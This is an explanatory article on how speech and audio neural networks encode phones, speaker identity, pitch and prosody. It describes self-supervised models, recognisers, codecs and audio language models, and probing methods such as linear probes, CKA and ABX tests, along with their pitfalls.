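# How audio models represent phones, speakers, prosody, pitch and sound events

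## Speech, sound and the models that process them

Audio models are neural networks that take recorded sound as input. Some transcribe speech, some compress sound and rebuild it, and some answer questions about a recording in text or in a synthetic voice. Nearly all of them first turn the sound into a sequence of vectors. A field of research studies what those vectors contain, such as which speech sound is being made, who is speaking, how high the voice is, and whether a dog is barking in the background. The field takes its vocabulary from phonetics, the study of speech sounds, and many of its methods from work on text and image networks. In *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, Pasad (2025) argues that this research is needed because vectors from large pre-trained networks have replaced hand-designed acoustic features almost everywhere in speech technology, yet a good score on a task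 does not show what a network learned or which of its layers encode it.

### What one word carries

A speaker takes 0.4 seconds to say the English word "seen". A microphone and a converter measure the air pressure 16,000 times a second, the usual rate for speech models, and produce a list of 6,400 numbers called the waveform.

The word "seen" consists of three phones, or speech sounds as produced: an *s*, a long *ee* and an *n*. Phonologists describe phones by their features. The *s* is voiceless, meaning the vocal folds do not vibrate, and it is a fricative, a hiss of air through a narrow gap. The vowel is voiced, with the tongue high and far forward. The *n* is voiced, and it is nasal because the air leaves through the nose. Many English speakers open the passage to the nose before the vowel ends, so the vowel of "seen" is partly nasal, unlike the vowel of "seed". The two vowels are different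 phones but the same phoneme, a category of sounds that distinguishes words in a language, because no two English words differ only in whether a vowel is nasal.

During the vowel and the *n* of "seen", the vocal folds of a fairly low voice open and close about 120 times a second. This rate is the fundamental frequency, or F0, and listeners hear it as pitch. The *s* has no F0. Prosody is the pattern of pitch, loudness, timing and stress over a stretch of speech, and it can turn "seen" into a question without changing a phone. Experiments need to separate absolute pitch from pitch relative to the speaker, because 160 Hz may be high for one speaker and low for another. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) measures both absolute F0 in hertz and whether a moment of speech lies above or below the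 speaker's own median.

The vocal folds produce energy at F0 and its multiples. The throat and mouth strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and the strengthened regions are called formants. For a typical adult man, the first two formants of *ee* lie near 300 and 2,300 Hz, while those of the vowel in "father" lie near 700 and 1,100 Hz. Roughly, the first formant falls as the tongue rises, and the second rises as the tongue moves forward. Formant frequencies also depend on the length of the vocal tract, so they are higher in a child's *ee* than in a man's. A single formant frequency therefore reflects both the vowel and the speaker, which is one reason it is hard for a machine to separate phones from speakers.

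Finally, the room, the microphone, background noise and any compression affect the recording. In their review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning*, Mohamed, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out that different tasks need different information from a recording. A speech recogniser, for example, should ignore the speaker's identity, which a speaker recogniser has to detect whatever words are spoken.

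### From waveform to frames

Some models start from a mel spectrogram. To make one, a program cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, measures the energy at each frequency in each window, and sums the energies within frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which approximates human hearing, so they are a few tens of hertz apart at low frequencies and a few hundred apart at high ones. The spectrogram shows energy over time and frequency, with formants visible as dark horizontal stripes. It leaves out phase, the exact alignment of the component waves.

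Other models take the raw waveform and learn their own first stage. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses seven layers of convolution, a sliding weighted sum over neighbouring values. Together, the layers shorten the sequence by a factor of 320 and produce one vector every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 25 milliseconds of sound. Each time step is called a frame. The word "seen" becomes about 20 frames, perhaps six for the *s*, eight for the vowel and six for the *n*. According to Mohamed and colleagues, phonemes in TIMIT, a standard corpus of read American English, last 70 milliseconds on average, so a phone normally spans three or four frames.

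These frames then pass through a transformer, the type of network at the core of most models described here. It is a stack of layers that each take in and output one vector per frame. Within a layer, attention moves information between frames. The layer multiplies each frame's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Frame $i$ then receives the sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, where the weight $a_{ij}$ is proportional to $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})$ and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Next, a feed-forward network processes each frame separately. Both steps add their result to the frame's existing vector, and interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After a few layers, a frame's vector may hold information that is not in its own 20 milliseconds of sound. For example, the vector for a frame in the middle of the vowel may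 hold information about the coming *n*, or about a voice heard two seconds earlier.

### Models that learn from speech alone

Self-supervised speech models train on recordings without transcripts. Researchers hide part of the input and train the network to predict something about the hidden part.

In wav2vec 2.0, Baevski and colleagues hide about half of the frames, in spans that average 299 milliseconds, long enough to cover the vowel and the *n* of "seen". A separate module replaces each frame from the convolutional stage by a combination of entries from two learned lists of 320 vectors each. For a hidden frame $t$, the transformer's output $c_t$ has to match the true entry $q_t$ better than it matches 100 distractors from other hidden frames of the same utterance. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

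$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde q)/\kappa)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $\kappa$ is a constant set to 0.1, and the sum covers the true entry and the distractors. This is a contrastive objective. The choice of distractors matters for what the network learns. Mohamed and colleagues note that distractors from the same utterance push the vectors towards ignoring the speaker, presumably because every candidate has the same voice and the voice cannot help to tell them apart.

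Self-supervised speech models train on audio first and on transcripts later, if at all. Baevski and colleagues pre-trained their larger model on 53,200 hours of audiobooks, then added a small output layer and trained it further on ten minutes of transcribed speech. With a language model helping to choose among candidate transcripts, the system got 4.8% of words wrong on a clean test set. The model must therefore have learned much of what speech recognition requires before it was trained on any transcripts.

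HuBERT has nearly the same architecture and a simpler objective. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first sort frames into 100 clusters by their mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact description of the broad shape of the spectrum, and train a network to predict the cluster number of each hidden frame. For the second stage, they sort the outputs of this network's sixth layer into 500 clusters and train again on those labels. Tanibata and colleagues stress that the second-stage network does not continue from the first one's weights, and they find that the new targets change which layers phones are easiest to decode from. These details apply to the Base model, which has 12 layers and 768 dimensions. The Large model has 24 layers and is trained once, on 60,000 hours instead of 960. Its targets come from the ninth layer of the finished Base model, so differences between Base and Large cannot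 be attributed to size alone.

*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps HuBERT's training task but mixes noise or a second speaker into part of some utterances, always less than half of the length. The targets still come from the original clean speech, so the network has to follow the original voice and ignore the added sound. Chen and colleagues wanted to preserve speaker information, which they thought earlier training methods did not sufficiently enforce. They also enlarged the training data to 94,000 hours by adding podcasts, YouTube recordings and parliamentary speech to the audiobooks.

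### Recognisers and codecs

OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, learns entirely from transcribed audio. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with matching text from the internet. Its encoder takes an 80-channel mel spectrogram with a 10-millisecond step, and a convolution halves the rate, again giving 20-millisecond frames. The decoder is a language model that attends to the encoder's output and writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Special tokens at the start set the language and the task, either transcription or translation into English.

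This objective directly rewards only information that affects the text, but that can include more than phones. Radford and colleagues kept punctuation and filtered out transcripts that looked machine-made, such as those without any commas, so a rising pitch on "seen?" can affect what the decoder should write. Because many of the transcripts included speakers' names, early versions of Whisper also predicted names, almost always incorrectly. A short round of further training on transcripts without names stopped this.

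A neural codec, by contrast, is trained to reproduce the sound itself. In *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021), an encoder turns the waveform into vectors, a quantiser replaces each vector with a few integers, and a decoder rebuilds the waveform from them. Training rewards a faithful copy and penalises output that a second network can distinguish from real audio. The integers therefore have to encode information about the speaker and the room as well as the words.

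The quantiser picks the entry closest to the vector from a first list, or codebook, subtracts that entry, picks the entry closest to the remainder from a second codebook, and so on. The sum of the chosen entries approximates the original vector. Zeghidour and colleagues use an example to explain why several codebooks are needed. At 6,000 bits a second and 75 frames a second, each frame gets 80 bits, and a single codebook would need $2^{80}$ entries to use them all. Eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each use the same 80 bits, 10 per codebook.

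A language model can use codec tokens, the chosen integers, as it uses words. *Discrete Audio Tokens*, a 2025 survey, separates acoustic tokens, which come from training for reconstruction, from "semantic" tokens. "Semantic" is used loosely here for units that stay stable when the acoustics vary, and has little to do with the meaning of words. Mimi, a codec designed for generating speech, mixes the two types. According to *SpectroStream* (2025), Mimi has the same stepwise quantiser, but training also pushes its first codebook to imitate WavLM, a self-supervised model. *AURA* (2026) reports that researchers have observed early codebooks in speech codecs carrying mainly content and later ones carrying finer detail, such as the speaker's voice. The division is not clean, at least in Mimi, where Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*,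 found phonological information in all eight codebooks.

### Audio language models

An audio language model joins an audio encoder to a language model that already handles text. *Voxtral* (2025) has the typical design: an encoder based on Whisper, an adapter that shortens the sequence fourfold, and a language model that generates the answer. In other designs, the adapter is called a projector. The one in *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) has about 18 million parameters, 0.45% as many as the language model. It reduces each encoder vector to 512 dimensions, then expands it to the 2,560 that the language model requires. The language model receives the resulting vectors among those for the words of the prompt, and gets all its information about the sound from them.

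The encoder is often Whisper's. *Qwen-Audio* (2023) started from it, and *It Hears, It Sees too* (2025) and *ChildVox* (2026) report that Qwen2-Audio did too, though they disagree about its language model (Qwen2-7B in the first, Qwen-7B in the second). Newer systems use other encoders. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) trained its encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of labelled audio, and the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) did the same for the successor with 40 million. *SALMONN-2* (2026) uses a self-supervised encoder and passes on a mixture of all 13 of its layers, while most designs pass on only the last. Some of these models also generate speech. In the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), a "Thinker" produces text, and a "Talker" generates speech tokens from that text and the Thinker's internal vectors.

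One practical difference between all these systems is how finely they divide time.

| Where the vectors come from | Time step | Vectors for "seen" (0.4 s) |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM, Whisper's encoder | 20 ms | about 20 |
| Qwen-Audio's encoder | 40 ms | 10 |
| Mimi, Voxtral's adapter, Qwen3-Omni's encoder | 80 ms | 5 |
| SALMONN-2's adapter | 100 ms | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder | 160 ms | 2 or 3 |

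At the bottom of the table, a single vector covers two or more phones, so assigning one phone to each frame no longer makes sense. Coarse steps can improve performance as well as save computation. In *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026), a model with a Whisper encoder scored 66.3 on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, with 80-millisecond steps, but only 46.1 with 40-millisecond steps. The drop was largest on speech questions. This result may well depend on the training recipe, since Qwen-Audio used 40-millisecond frames.

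### Presence, arrangement and use

The question of whether Whisper "represents voicing", the feature that separates "zeal" from "seal", could be about presence, arrangement or use. Voicing is present in a layer if some procedure can recover it from that layer's vectors. It has a regular arrangement if, for example, the step from *s* to *z* points in the same direction as the step from *t* to *d*. Whisper uses it if the voicing information in those vectors affects which word the model outputs. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others.

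Researchers usually test whether a property is present by training a probe, a small classifier or regressor, to predict it from the model's frozen vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information in a form that this kind of probe can extract. That alone is a weak finding, because the waveform already contains everything audible, and a powerful enough probe could recover voicing from the raw samples. It is more informative to find out how simple a probe can be and still succeed, and at which layer. A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent, since a different probe might have succeeded.

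Researchers study how vectors are arranged by examining their geometry, including distances, directions and subspaces, and by scoring how similar two sets of vectors are. Pasad warns that findings from such analyses can suffer from confirmation bias if taken alone, and she checks hers against baselines and several other methods.

To test whether a model uses the information it encodes, researchers have to change its activations and see how the output changes. If removing the voicing direction from a layer makes Whisper write "seal" for "zeal" and leaves other words intact, the model was relying on that direction. If the output doesn't change, a copy of the information may remain in another frame or layer. A large effect may mean only that the altered activations are unlike any the network produced in training.

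Saloev and colleagues studied the codec Mimi using two sentences from TIMIT, one with 58 speakers and the other with 55. They labelled each 80-millisecond token of the first codebook with the phoneme that fills most of it. On average, a token's most frequent phoneme accounts for 89% of its occurrences. This figure overstates how closely tokens match phonemes, because the first sentence supplies only 2,436 token occurrences for a codebook of 2,048 entries, and a token that occurs once can have only one phoneme. A comparison with chance is stronger evidence that the tokens carry phoneme information. In the first sentence, knowing the token removes 84% of the uncertainty about the phoneme, 3.8 times the figure for randomly assigned tokens.

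The first codebook's tokens predict phonemes well, but the codebook is not like an alphabet, because each phoneme is spread across several tokens. A phoneme's most frequent token covers only 39% of cases, and the effective number of tokens per phoneme is about six. For *s*, *r* and several others, the tokens in one sentence barely overlap with those in the other. Neighbouring sounds probably explain much of this variation, since they often fall within the same 80 milliseconds.

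To test whether Mimi's decoder uses the information in a given codebook, Saloev and colleagues replaced every token of that codebook with one constant value, decoded the result into audio, and counted the errors a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser made on it. This test can show that intelligible speech depends on the codebook, but not that it depends on the phoneme information in particular, because the replacement also removes everything else in the codebook.

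## How information is measured in a model's layers

To measure what information a layer contains, researchers run recordings through a trained model, save the vectors that the layer produces, and pair each one with a label, such as the phone being spoken at that moment. A probe is a model trained to predict the labels from the vectors. ABX tests compare distances between vectors. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare whole sets of vectors.

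### Probes and their capacity

A linear probe for phones computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each phone and turns these sums into probabilities. For a vector $h$ and a phone $y$,

$$p(y \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot h + b_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'} \cdot h + b_{y'})}$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights $w$ and offsets $b$ to minimize the average of $-\log p(y \mid h)$ for the correct phone, and does not change the speech model. The researcher then scores the probe on held-out recordings. To predict a number such as F0, the probe outputs a single weighted sum, and the usual score is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for.

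A small nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer, which lets it separate two phones with a bent boundary, while a linear probe can only use a flat one. Tanibata and colleagues use a probe with 256 hidden units. For vectors of 768 entries and 38 phones, such a probe has about 207,000 parameters, compared with 29,000 for a linear probe.

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's 2021 review of the method, describes both positions. One is that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information a layer holds. The other is that a powerful probe may memorise its training data, and then its score reflects the probe more than the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task to check for this. They gave every word a random label, trained the same probe on those labels, and subtracted its score from the score on the real labels.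 The difference, which they called selectivity, tended to be high for linear probes and low for nonlinear ones. Belinkov notes that the control suits properties of individual words, but that it is less clear how to extend it to other properties.

Tanibata and colleagues ran a simpler check after finding that phones became easier to decode from the upper layers of HuBERT in its second training stage. They removed the probe's hidden layer and repeated the test. The best layer was the same at all three checkpoints they compared, and the average score in layers 10 to 12 still rose, from 0.56 to 0.72 without the hidden layer and from 0.61 to 0.74 with it. The probe's capacity therefore can't explain the change.

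### Mutual information

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y; h) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

With 39 equally common phones and natural logarithms, the uncertainty $H(Y)$ is 3.66 nats. If a probe's average loss on held-out data is 1.2 nats, the remaining uncertainty $H(Y \mid h)$ is at most 1.2, apart from sampling error, so the vectors carry at least 2.46 nats of information about the phone. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) sets out this reading of probes, and *Revisiting Self-supervised Learning of Speech Representation from a Mutual Information Perspective* (Liu, Yeh and Glass, 2024) uses linear probes in the same way.

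This helps explain why probe scores often rise towards the middle of a network, even though each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone and so cannot add information about the input. Choi and colleagues studied word classification in XLS-R, a 24-layer multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0. A linear probe's estimate of the information about words peaked in the middle layers. A probe with 1,000 hidden units gave higher estimates, and retraining all the remaining layers as one large probe gave even higher estimates, with less of a peak. The later layers therefore still contained much of the information about words, but in a form that a linear probe could not extract.

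A peak may also occur because attention moves information between frames. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) point out in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* that a single frame can gain information about its phone from the rest of the utterance, or lose it to other frames, even though the layer as a whole gains none.

Pasad and colleagues estimate mutual information without training a classifier. They average the frames in the central third of each phone, where neighbouring sounds interfere least, and sort a large sample of these averages into 500 clusters. They then assign about 7,600 new phone segments to the nearest cluster and count how often each cluster $c$ occurs with each phone $y$:

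$$I(C; Y) = \sum_{c,y} p(c,y) \log \frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)}$$

The 19,500 possible pairs of cluster and phone far outnumber the segments, and such sparse counts tend to push the estimate up, so comparisons between layers are more reliable than the absolute values.

### Comparing sets of vectors

CCA takes two descriptions of the same $n$ frames, for example a layer's vectors $X$ and the mel spectrogram $Y$. It finds the weighted sum of $X$'s entries and the weighted sum of $Y$'s entries that correlate most strongly:

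$$\rho_1 = \max_{v,w}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xv, Yw)$$

It then finds the next most correlated pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many pairs as the smaller description has dimensions. The score is the average of the correlations $\rho_i$. Pasad and colleagues use a weighted average that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the data. In wav2vec 2.0, they found that the layers become less similar to the output of the convolutional stage with depth and then more similar again, except for the last two. After further training for speech recognition, the final few layers no longer become more similar to that output again.

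Stretching a layer along some direction doesn't change its plain CCA score, so a direction with little variance counts as much as one with a lot. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that any measure with this property fails when there are at least as many dimensions as examples. With 768 dimensions and 700 frames, for example, some weighted sum of the dimensions fits any list of 700 numbers exactly, so every correlation is 1.

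They proposed CKA instead. It compares the frames with one another inside each representation, using the dot product of every pair, and then measures how well the two tables of dot products agree. If every column of $X$ and $Y$ has a mean of zero, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating a layer's vectors or multiplying them all by one number leaves the score unchanged, but stretching a single direction changes it.

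*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) notes that standard CKA gives inflated scores when there are few samples relative to dimensions, even for random representations. For two unrelated sets of Gaussian noise, each with $n$ samples and $p$ dimensions, the expected score is roughly $p/(n+p)$. With 768 dimensions, that is 0.88 for 100 frames and 0.07 for 10,000 frames. A debiased version corrects this and can range from −1 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reaches nearly the same correction by comparing the score with scores from randomly permuted data.

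*Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chung, Belinkov and Glass, 2020) used linear CKA to compare nine speech models, each trained with one of three objectives. Models trained with the same objective were always more similar than models trained with different objectives, even when the models with different objectives shared an architecture. A high CKA score means that recordings with similar representations in one model tend to have similar representations in the other, but it does not show which properties of the speech determine that similarity.

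### The ABX test

The ABX test needs no training. For example, it can compare two recordings by one speaker, *A* of "bag" and *B* of "beg", with a third, *X*, of "bag" by someone else. The test succeeds if the model's vectors for *X* are closer to those for *A* than to those for *B*.

The recordings differ in length, so dynamic time warping aligns them first. In this invented example, *A* and *B* have three frames each and *X* has four, because the speaker in *X* draws out the vowel. Each entry is the distance between two frames. For simplicity, the consonants of *A* and *B* are equally far from those of *X*.

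| | *X*, frame 1 (b) | *X*, frame 2 (vowel) | *X*, frame 3 (vowel) | *X*, frame 4 (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b of *A* or *B* | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| vowel of *A*, "bag" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| vowel of *B*, "beg" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| g of *A* or *B* | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The alignment starts at the first frame of both recordings, ends at the last, and may advance in one or in both at each step. If $\delta_{ij}$ is the distance between frame $i$ of one recording and frame $j$ of the other, the cheapest path to that pair costs

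$$C(i,j) = \delta_{ij} + \min\{C(i-1,j-1),\ C(i-1,j),\ C(i,j-1)\}$$

For *A*, the path with the smallest total distance matches its one vowel frame to both vowel frames of *X*, and the total is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7. Dividing this by the path's four steps gives a distance of 0.175 between *A* and *X*. For *B*, the same path has a total of 1.1, which gives a distance of 0.275. *X* is closer to *A*, so this triplet scores 1. It would score 0 if *B* were closer and 0.5 for a tie. The error rate is 1 minus the average score over many triplets, and chance is 50%.

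*fastabx* (Poli, Chemla and Dupoux, 2025), a software library for ABX tests, defines each task by what varies and what stays fixed. A standard phoneme task compares sounds with the same neighbours, and *X* comes either from the same speaker as *A* and *B* or from a different one. The reverse task tests whether two recordings of the same phoneme are closer when they come from one speaker than when they come from two. Poli and colleagues ran both tests on HuBERT and WavLM before and after Spin, a short further training meant to make the vectors independent of the speaker. Spin made speakers harder to tell apart, as intended. The test also works on discrete tokens. *GSLM2* (2026) treats each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so two frames are either identical or at the maximum distance.

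An ABX test uses the whole vector, whereas a probe can use only the few directions that help. Sun, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prosodic ABX* that probing shows that prosodic information exists in a representation, but not that it is prominent there. Prominence matters for clustering frames or comparing recordings by distance.

### Choices that change a score

Measuring single frames can lead to a different conclusion than measuring averages. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, tested three speech models, each in a trained version and a version with random weights. In the two recurrent networks, which process sound step by step, a probe on single frames identified phones nearly as well in the random version as in the trained one. The random networks mix each frame with the ones before it, which helps a frame-level probe. When the probe had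 to predict which phones occurred in an utterance from the average of all its frames, it did far better on the trained version. However, averaging discards the order of events, so a rising pitch can have the same average as a falling one.

The amount of surrounding sound also affects the measured error rate. Sun and colleagues usually gave the models words cut out of their sentences. When they gave the models whole Japanese sentences and compared only the frames of the target words, the error rate fell by a median of 9.4 percentage points at the best layer. Small software errors can affect such numbers too. Poli and colleagues found that a widely used ABX program had always cut off the last frame.

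A probe should normally be tested on speakers it wasn't trained on, or it may succeed by memorizing individual voices. Tanibata and colleagues held out 6 of 20 speakers for their pitch tests. This isn't possible for speaker identity, because the probe has to be trained on every speaker it will identify. Chung and colleagues instead held out other utterances by the same 259 people. If those come from the same recording sessions as the training utterances, the probe may be able to identify speakers from the sound of the room and microphone.

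Unequal class sizes can inflate accuracy, because a probe that always answers with the most common phone gets some frames right without using the vectors. Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 address this by calculating a score for each class and averaging the scores. (F1 combines the share of a class that the probe finds with the share of its answers naming that class that are correct.) Chrupała and colleagues' relative error reduction instead measures how much of the error from always choosing the most common class the probe removes. A probe with 60% accuracy removes 20% of that error if the most common class makes up 50% of the data, and 58% if it makes up 5%.

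Chance is often too low a baseline, because even an untrained network passes on much of its input. After only 100 training steps, Tanibata and colleagues' models already scored 0.65 to 0.68 at finding phone boundaries, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 at the end of training. The score for pitch relative to the speaker's median rose from 0.74 to about 0.85. The score for phoneme identity rose much more, from 0.18 to 0.76 in HuBERT and 0.83 in wav2vec 2.0. Training therefore accounted for most of the phoneme score but less than half of the other two. Speaker probes score lower on some trained models than on an untrained network. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control.

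### When one property gives away another

Suppose the men in a corpus have an average F0 of 120 Hz and the women 210 Hz, with a standard deviation of 25 Hz across the voiced frames in each group. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, a single threshold at 165 Hz assigns 96% of the frames to the right sex. A probe that decodes sex from a layer may therefore be using only pitch.

A probe can also score well on F0 without being able to tell a rising pitch from a falling one. In the same corpus, a probe that detects only the speaker's sex can predict 120 Hz for every man and 210 Hz for every woman. If the two groups are the same size, its $R^2$ is 0.76. Tanibata and colleagues' label for relative pitch prevents this because it counts half of every speaker's voiced frames as high, so the speaker's sex or identity doesn't help predict it.

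Where relabelling is impossible, one can measure what the layer adds to the suspected confound. One of Chrupała and colleagues' models learned to match spoken captions to photographs, and similar photographs tend to have captions with similar words. Its layers could therefore seem to encode phone sequences when they encoded the content of the images. Chrupała and colleagues predicted how similar two captions' phone sequences were, first from the images alone, with squared error $e_Z$, and then from the images and the layer together, with error $e_{XZ}$. The share of the error that the layer removes is

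$$R^2_{\text{partial}} = \frac{e_Z - e_{XZ}}{e_Z}$$

In the top layers, the vectors still improved the prediction substantially, so the images did not explain the whole result.

### Decodable, used and prominent

Even a probe with perfect controls shows only that a layer contains information, not that the model uses it, which Belinkov considers a main limitation of the method. The probe is trained separately from the model, and its task may be unrelated to the model's. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this concern on text models. Some were trained on control datasets in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property from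 these models about as well as from models trained on ordinary data.

A probe score also doesn't show how much of the representation a property takes up. In vectors of 768 entries, one entry might be +1 for voiced frames and −1 for voiceless ones, while the others vary just as much for unrelated reasons. A linear probe would decode voicing perfectly, even though voicing accounts for only 0.13% of the variance. For the same reason, probe scores can't show which of two properties takes up more of the representation.

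### Reversing the probe

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reply to the second objection with what they call an encoding probe. They predict the vectors from the properties, the reverse of what an ordinary probe does, and measure how much worse the prediction becomes when each property is left out.

The properties are acoustic measurements (25 numbers including pitch and formants), the probability of each phone, the speaker's identity, the grammar of the sentence, and a 100-number description of the current word. Shen and colleagues collected them for about 230,000 frames of LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook recordings. With the properties in a matrix $Z$ and a layer's vectors in $X$, they used ridge regression, which finds the weights $B$ that minimise

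$$\lVert X - ZB \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert B \rVert_F^2$$

where the second term discourages large weights. The score is the unexplained variance, $1 - R^2$, on held-out frames. They then removed one group of properties and fitted the regression again. The rise in unexplained variance measures what that group contributes beyond all the others, on a scale that is the same for speakers and phones. If two groups overlap, neither gets credit for the shared part, so Shen and colleagues also removed groups together.

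They compared three versions of wav2vec 2.0: the base model, one tuned for speech recognition, and one they tuned themselves for speaker identification. They also trained ordinary linear probes for comparison. The base model's balanced accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Layer | Speaker | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the transformer) | 43.7 | 39.9 |
| 3 | 70.4 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 45.7 | 69.8 |
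| 9 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| 12 | 94.5 | 46.3 |

In the encoding probe, removing the acoustic measurements hurt the reconstruction more than removing the speaker did, at every layer of both the base model and the one tuned for recognition. Phones also contributed more than the speaker. These results differ from the figures above, which might suggest that speaker identity dominates the last layer. Tuning for recognition made the speaker's contribution even smaller. In the upper layers, it also increased the contribution of phones and reduced that of acoustics.

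In the model tuned to identify speakers, the top layers encode almost nothing but the speaker. From about layer 7 upwards, removing phones or acoustics made hardly any difference, while removing the speaker left nearly all of the variance unexplained. Ordinary probes still decoded phones from those layers with some success. They also decoded speakers at better than the baseline from the top layers of the model tuned for speech recognition, where the speaker contributed very little. In both cases, a classifier could use information that made up only a tiny part of the vector.

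The method also separates words from grammar, which ordinary probes conflate because many words belong to only one part of speech. In the text model BERT and both speech models (the base model and the one tuned for recognition), word information contributed more to the reconstruction than grammar did, but removing grammar still made the reconstruction worse. Both contributions were larger in BERT than in the speech models, and tuning for recognition increased both.

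Rankings of different properties deserve some caution, because a property described by more numbers can explain more variance. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word description from 100 numbers to 25, to match the acoustic group, the description kept only about 57% of its contribution on average. They consider comparisons of one property across models more reliable. Shuffling a group's values instead of deleting them gave nearly the same results, so the number of inputs to the regression does not by itself explain the gaps. The regression is linear, so it would miss much of an effect such as a speaker's voice changing some phones and not others. It is also observational, so it does not show whether the model uses any of the properties.

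The most striking result may depend on the data. Shen and colleagues tuned their speaker-identification model on the same 100-hour part of LibriSpeech from which they drew the frames for the probe, so the model had already learned to separate those speakers. Another version of wav2vec 2.0, tuned for the same task on a different corpus, VoxCeleb, gave results much like the base model's. Shen and colleagues suggest that the different corpus or differences in the tuning procedure could explain this.

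## Where phones are encoded, by layer and by stage of training

Shen and colleagues' linear probes identified phones much better from layers 6 and 9 of wav2vec 2.0 than from its first or last layers. Pasad and colleagues had found a similar rise and fall in 2021, with the mutual information between phones and clustered vectors peaking around layers 6 and 7 of the 12-layer Base model. They linked the fall to the training task. The network has to identify a quantised version of the convolutional stage's output, so it is natural for its last layers to resemble the input again.

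In the 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours, phone information peaks at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19. It dips in between, roughly where information about whole words is highest. A model of the same size trained on 960 hours doesn't show this dip, so Pasad and colleagues attribute the dip to the larger training set.

*Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) extended the comparison to eleven models, using CCA to relate phone labels to the vectors of about 7,000 phone segments. In wav2vec 2.0 and other models that learn to recover the convolutional stage's output, phone information peaked in the middle layers. In HuBERT and WavLM, whose targets are clusters of vectors from an intermediate layer, phone information was concentrated nearer the top. Vectors in an untrained network changed little from layer to layer, so the architecture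 alone does not produce these profiles.

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT differ both in their loss and in where their targets come from. Pasad and colleagues suspected that the source of the targets matters more, because Hsu and colleagues had found a lower peak in first-stage HuBERT, whose targets are clusters of acoustic features. One model complicates this account. data2vec learns to predict an average of the top layers of a teacher network, yet *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) reports that phones are easiest to decode from its late middle layers, as in wav2vec 2.0. Deep targets are therefore not enough to keep phone information at the top.

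The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 Base use far fewer directions than its earlier layers, which may partly explain why phones are hard to decode there. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *InsideSSL*, measured how evenly an utterance's vectors spread over the available directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In most models, including HuBERT and WavLM, the score fell only from about 0.82 to 0.75 through the layers. In wav2vec 2.0 Base it dropped sharply around layer 11, almost to the level of a mel spectrogram.

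### Phones during training

To track phone information during training, Tanibata and colleagues trained HuBERT Base and wav2vec 2.0 Base from scratch on 960 hours of LibriSpeech and saved checkpoints from update 100 to update 650,000. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe on each of the 12 layers to identify 38 phones in TIMIT, using 3,696 utterances for training and 1,344 for testing.

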